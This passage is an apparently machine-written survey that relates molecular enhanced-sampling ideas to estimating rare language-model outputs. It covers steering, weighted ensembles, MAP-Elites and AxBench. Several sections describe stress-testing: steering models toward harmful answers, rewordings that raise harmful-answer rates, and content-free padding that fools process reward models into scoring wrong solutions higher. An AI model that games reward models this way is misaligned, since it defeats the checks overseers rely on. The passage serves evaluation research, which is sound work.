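For example, suppose that one output in 1,000 has the feature, that a harmful behaviour occurs in one in a million of those, and that it never occurs without the feature. The original model shows the behaviour once in a billion outputs. If outputs with the feature receive a reward r with r/β = 7, their odds rise by a factor of about 1,100. The feature then appears in 52% of outputs and the behaviour in about one in 1.9 million. With r/β = 14, nearly every output has the feature, and the behaviour occurs about once in a million outputs. Larger rewards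 for the feature cannot raise the rate above one in a million. Rewarding the behaviour itself removes this limit, and r/β = 21 would produce it in more than half of all outputs.

Penalties have a similar limit. If the behaviour also occurs in one in a billion outputs that lack the feature, removing the feature completely only halves the behaviour's total frequency.

These limits apply to the ideal optimum, which real training may not reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a reward that only distinguishes valid outputs from invalid ones. The ideal solution would drop the invalid outputs and keep the original model's ranking of the valid ones, but the network may be unable to represent that distribution. It can easily learn to repeat a few valid outputs instead, which is called mode collapse, and a small β pushes training in this direction. In the example, a collapsed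 model would probably lose the harmful behaviour altogether, but if one of its few remaining outputs showed the behaviour, the behaviour would become common.

The feature must also remain a fixed function of the output. If the s used in the reward is computed from the activations of the network being trained, training can change how those activations relate to the output. Computing s from a frozen copy of the original network avoids this.

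### Rare outputs and trapped searches

The behaviour in the example is rare, but the model does not get trapped, because a language model normally writes each output from scratch, which makes its outputs independent samples. Three million outputs from the fully rewarded model would have a 95% chance of including the behaviour at least once. If half of the outputs with the feature share some property, the chance that ten independent outputs with the feature all lack it is about one in 1,000. A search that changes one output step by step could go a million steps without finding that property.

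Dorman and colleagues ran a search of this kind on TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories. They wanted to know how often it produces text that is hard to read, as measured by the automated readability index:

ARI = 4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

At each step, their Markov chain cuts the story and the model writes a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new story based on its score under the bias. A cut near the beginning replaces almost everything, so in principle the chain can reach any story. Under a strong bias, however, a new story usually scores much worse than the current one. If it lowers the exponent in the biased distribution by 15, the chain accepts it about once in 3.3 million attempts, the same factor as for a barrier of 15 kT.

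According to *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), the main practical drawback of Markov chain methods is that the number of steps needed can grow exponentially after a poor start or with poor proposals. The paper addresses this by moving through a series of intermediate distributions. Dorman and colleagues likewise increased the bias in ten stages and combined the results with MBAR, which is also used to combine data from umbrella sampling windows. They discarded every stage in which the Gelman-Rubin statistic exceeded 1.1. This statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and is close to one when the chains agree.

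Using about as many tokens as 4.2 million ordinary outputs, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling can reach. But doubling the length of the chains changed some of the lowest estimates by nearly their full value, so those estimates are reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

Many of the hardest texts contained one enormous word that repeated a single syllable dozens of times. The model gives such text a high probability, although no person would write it. Because the index depends on average word length, a single 130-letter word raises the index of a 60-word text by about 10.

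The bias worked as intended. It doesn't change the proportions among texts with the same index, so it mostly produces the kinds of hard-to-read text that the model is most likely to write. Fluent legal prose would remain as rare among texts with a given index as it was without the bias. A researcher looking for it would have to bias a second variable, such as the amount of repetition.

### What guided searches have missed

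A search can also miss outputs because its proposals cannot represent the combination that causes them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular token, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. One method raises the probability of input tokens that favor the chosen output, treating each position separately, then reweights the results. Wu and Hilton warn that this method can miss the most important inputs if the output depends on a combination of tokens, such as the last two being the same.

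Suppose each of these two positions can hold any of 100 equally likely tokens, and the target appears whenever they match, which happens in 1% of inputs. A search that chooses the two tokens independently can make matches nearly certain only by putting one particular token in both positions almost every time. It then finds only one of the 100 possible kinds of match. Its reweighted estimate would typically be about 0.01%, a hundred times too low, and repeated runs that favoured the same token would agree. Wu and Hilton's second method uses a Markov chain, which can represent such combinations but can also get trapped.

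Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, for the rarest targets, both methods often find no suitable input and return an estimate of zero. A third method, by Wu and Hilton, avoids the search. It splits the activations from n inputs into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder to obtain n² artificial samples. This assumes that the part and the remainder are independent, as s and y are when the energy separates and a hidden barrier does not distort the profile. Parulekar and Liu find that the assumption distorts the estimates, mainly by making them too high.

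Their own method raises a threshold in stages. At each stage it discards the activations that score below the threshold, copies the rest and moves the copies with a Markov chain. If 10% pass at each of nine stages, the method can estimate a probability of one in a billion. It often had the lowest error when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. It could still lose a region that scores poorly at first and well later, because every copy comes from an activation that passed the early thresholds.

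### A reaction coordinate for text

The closest counterpart to a collective variable is the "reaction coordinate" in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). The paper applies the weighted ensemble method, which researchers also used for the arginine peptides, to partly written texts. The original model writes every new token, and at regular checkpoints the program groups the texts by their reaction coordinate. It then copies texts in sparsely populated groups, removes some from crowded groups and adjusts their weights to compensate.

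Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average for any coordinate, because the weights preserve the total probability of each group. The choice of coordinate affects only how much the estimates vary. An ideal coordinate would be the probability that a given beginning leads to the target event. This probability is the counterpart of the committor and is just as hard to calculate.

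Researchers tested several coordinates on toxic stories from a small model that produced about 1.2 toxic outputs per 100,000. Grouping texts by how toxic they already were needed about 2.6 times as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision, and random groups needed more than five times as many. It is often hard to tell from an unfinished story how it will end. The best coordinate used the model's internal activations early on and the toxicity score later, and needed about half as many samples as direct sampling. These ratios of sample counts are more informative than the average estimates, which varied so much between runs that even an apparent error of 50% for the toxicity score is within the noise.

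Liu and colleagues also compared their weighted ensemble method with two others that build a special sampling distribution for the target event. They set up all three for a strict definition of toxicity, then reused the samples for a broader one. The two specialised methods gave estimates 58% and 61% too low, while the weighted ensemble's errors were between 1% and 14%. The specialised methods had concentrated on outputs that met the strict definition, so they had too few samples of the others.

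A specialised search can do worse than ordinary sampling. In a test on harmful requests about illegal goods, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer in 0.25% of ordinary samples. One specialised method found no harmful answers in five runs of 1,024 samples each, whereas ordinary sampling would have produced about 13 in total.

### Searching for variety

Some searches deliberately spread out along chosen features. MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method, divides the feature space into cells and keeps the best solution it has found in each. It repeatedly mutates one of these solutions and keeps the result if it scores higher than the solution already in its cell. When the search is for a network's failures, two different failures that fall into the same cell compete and only the higher-scoring one is kept, much as a poor collective variable merges two states into one free-energy valley.

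Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, used MAP-Elites to attack models that score each step of a mathematical solution. They searched for edits that make a correct answer wrong but raise its score, using a grid of 25 cells for five kinds of edit at five sizes. When the total score was the average over all steps, they found 44 successful edits in ten cells for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

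The labels of the cells suggested the wrong mechanism. Most of the strongest attacks added confident but false verification steps, so deception seemed to be the cause. Shihab and Afrin then ran a control with simple edits, including padding without any content. It produced 47 successes, all from the two kinds of padding. The arithmetic explains why. If a solution has k steps with an average score r, adding m steps with an average score u changes the total by

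m(u − r)/(k + m)

Adding four padding steps that average 0.9 to four steps that average 0.6 raises the overall average to 0.75, regardless of what the padding contains. When the score was set by the lowest step instead, padding could not raise it, and the search found only one success.

MAP-Elites also had no advantage in covering the grid. With the same number of evaluations, it found successful attacks in 10 cells, while random changes and a systematic pass through the grid each found them in 12. MAP-Elites, which searches for variety, still did much better than a search for the single strongest attack, which filled only three cells.

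Even nearly complete coverage does not limit the worst remaining failure. In an artificial landscape of 576 cells with known severities, Shihab and Afrin repaired every cell that the search had visited. The worst severity, initially 1, was still 0.62 when 96% of the cells had been repaired. They prove that no guarantee about the worst case can follow from the fraction alone. A guarantee requires a limit on how quickly severity can change:

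worst severity ≤ ε + L r

where ε is the worst severity among the tested attacks, r is the largest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one, and L is the steepest possible change per unit of distance. The distance has to include everything that affects severity. If it depends only on the cell labels, it misses any variation inside a cell, for the same reason that a flat histogram along s gives no information about the hidden states.

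*Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) argues that MAP-Elites is limited by its reliance on features chosen in advance when the right ones are not apparent, and proposes an unsupervised alternative. Learning the features from the search's results would probably face the same circular problem as learned collective variables, because the search cannot supply examples of behaviour it has never produced.

### Steering moves the activations directly

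In its simplest form, steering replaces an activation vector h with

h + αw

where w is the feature's direction and α the strength. One way to find w is to average the activations over texts that show a concept, do the same for texts that do not, and subtract the second average from the first. Another is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation vector as a sum of a few of them.

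Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the steps for an SAE. The program calculates how strongly each dictionary feature is active and records the error e, the part of the activation vector that the dictionary fails to reproduce. It then sets one feature's strength z to a new value α, rebuilds the vector and adds e back. Since the rebuilding is linear, the result is simply

h + (α − z)w

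Whatever the dictionary leaves out stays unchanged at that layer. Jørgensen and Hansen note that a dictionary may not contain every feature. A researcher therefore cannot steer a missing feature by name, or see a change in it by listing all the dictionary's features.

So far this resembles a bias that leaves orthogonal motions alone, but the rest of the analogy fails. A longer simulation can eventually cross a hidden barrier, but generating more outputs from a steered network does not improve a poor direction, because the first output already comes from the new distribution. Steering also changes the probabilities of outputs that share the same feature, because later layers process a different vector, so the one-in-a-million ceiling from the training example does not apply. Steering towards a feature could make a behaviour far more common among outputs with that feature, or remove it.

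Side effects can arise at the steered layer itself. The dictionary has many more directions than the activations have dimensions, so the directions overlap. If two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 10 units along one also adds 3 along the other.

### Steering with reweighting

Steering normally provides no correction back to the original model, but for text one can calculate it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, steer a model towards harmful answers and weight each answer x by

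p(x)/q(x)

where p is its probability under the original model and q its probability under the steered one. Both are products of token probabilities, which the two models provide. This plays the part of exp(V/kT) in a biased simulation.

Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most probable token, but it answered 74% harmfully at least once in 10,000 random samples. With steering, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall than direct sampling. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts. They chose the steering strength carefully because strong steering produces more harmful answers but also makes them less like the original model's.

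The correction has the same weakness as reweighting a trapped run. If the steered model almost never produces one kind of harmful answer, a finite sample will usually omit it and the estimate will be too low. Angell and colleagues can keep every answer possible by mixing some of the original model's probability into each token. With a 10% share, however, this only caps the weight of a 100-token answer at 10¹⁰⁰. Their reference runs of 10,000 samples are also too small to check the smallest estimates, one of which is 5 × 10⁻¹².

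This is one of the two specialised methods whose estimates were too low for the broader definition of toxicity. When Liu and colleagues tested it on harmful requests, its estimates were 31% and 44% too low in two categories and 129% too high in a third. Each test used only five runs, and they were testing a competing method.

### How well steering works

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering with simpler ways of controlling a model. It covers 500 concepts at each of two layers in two versions of Google's Gemma 2. For each concept, the steered model answers ten ordinary instructions at each of 14 steering strengths. Half of the instructions are used to choose the best strength and the other half to test it. A second language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is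 the harmonic mean of these three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method detects a concept in a text. The averages were:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
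| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe, trained to detect | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Methods that were good at detection were not always good at steering. The linear probe was among the best for detection but among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. Collective variables can show the same mismatch, but the cause may be different in neural networks, which have no transition state to cross.

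With every steering method, the model followed instructions less well as the steering strength increased. When steering was applied in earlier layers, the concept also became less apparent beyond a certain strength. Later layers might partly cancel the added vector. AxBench rates only the final text, so it cannot distinguish this cancellation from a poor direction.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that bad labels explain much of the poor result for SAEs. Wu and colleagues took their labels from an automatic system and acknowledge that this contributed to the result. Jørgensen and Hansen instead compared each feature's activity with the tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches per site. For several sites, steering with these features worked about as well as LoRA, a standard light fine-tuning method, but overall it worked less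 well than prompting. This is good evidence that some dictionary features control what their labels describe. But they tested only the best matches, so the result does not show that a dictionary contains a usable feature for any given concept.

The average effect also hides large differences between prompts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering directions from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely across samples and was often the opposite of what was intended. Each direction was an average of activation differences, and steering worked better when those differences pointed in similar directions.

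That result suggests one way a hidden variable could matter. Suppose a network represents a concept along one direction in some contexts and along a perpendicular direction in others. The average of the two directions lies at 45 degrees to both and fits neither well. If the two directions are opposite, the average is zero. More samples would not help, but separate steering directions for the two contexts might. A similar problem arises in enhanced sampling when a bias flattens the combined free energy of two channels but not the free energy of either channel on its own.

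Other studies also show that success depends on the setting. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which moderate steering lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by only a couple of percentage points, and another in which small changes in wording often made steering less effective. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether steering can make a model acknowledge, in its written reasoning, a hint it received. In Qwen-3.5 9B, directions from every dataset worked on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but steering was not consistently effective on the other datasets. In the smaller Gemma-3 4B, the effect on GPQA was close to zero. The effect of a transferred direction was related to how well steering worked in the new setting, not to how well it had worked in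 the original one.

### Which tests carry over

Researchers can run a step-by-step search from different starting points, as they do in molecular simulations. The starting outputs should differ in properties that the search does not control. If every chain begins with an ordinary children's story, the chains may agree because they all missed the same kind of text. When chains disagree, their outputs are worth reading before being discarded, since the disagreement may be the only sign of a missing variable.

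All these methods benefit from measuring quantities that nobody steered. AxBench does this by scoring fluency and instruction-following, and the readability study does it by counting repeated tokens. KL-regularised training allows a more specific test, because among outputs with the same value of the rewarded feature, every other property should be as common as it was before training. If a property occurred in 10% of such outputs, 1,000 such outputs from the trained model are enough to measure its new frequency to within about two percentage points. A larger change means that training has done more than favour the feature. For example, the model may have collapsed onto a few outputs.

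A researcher can also adapt the committor test by taking several unfinished texts with the same value of the reaction coordinate and having the original model complete each one many times. If some texts lead to the target event much more often than others, the coordinate is missing information that helps predict the event. Very rare events require too many completions, so the test is most practical near the end of a text or for more common events.

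For steering, the equivalent of changing the starting point is changing the prompt, dataset or direction. Individual results also matter, because a positive average can include many prompts on which steering had the opposite effect. Signs such as hysteresis or a variable that suddenly sticks have no obvious counterpart in steering, since each steered output starts afresh.

Independent sampling of a network's outputs can put an upper limit on the probability of a behaviour that never appears. Molecular simulation lacks this assurance, because a state that no simulation has reached may still be the most probable one. If three million independent outputs do not show a behaviour, its probability is below one in a million with 95% confidence, provided that the researcher would recognise the behaviour and that the prompts resemble those in actual use. The second condition is hard to meet, because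 Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in the wording of a request can raise the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.
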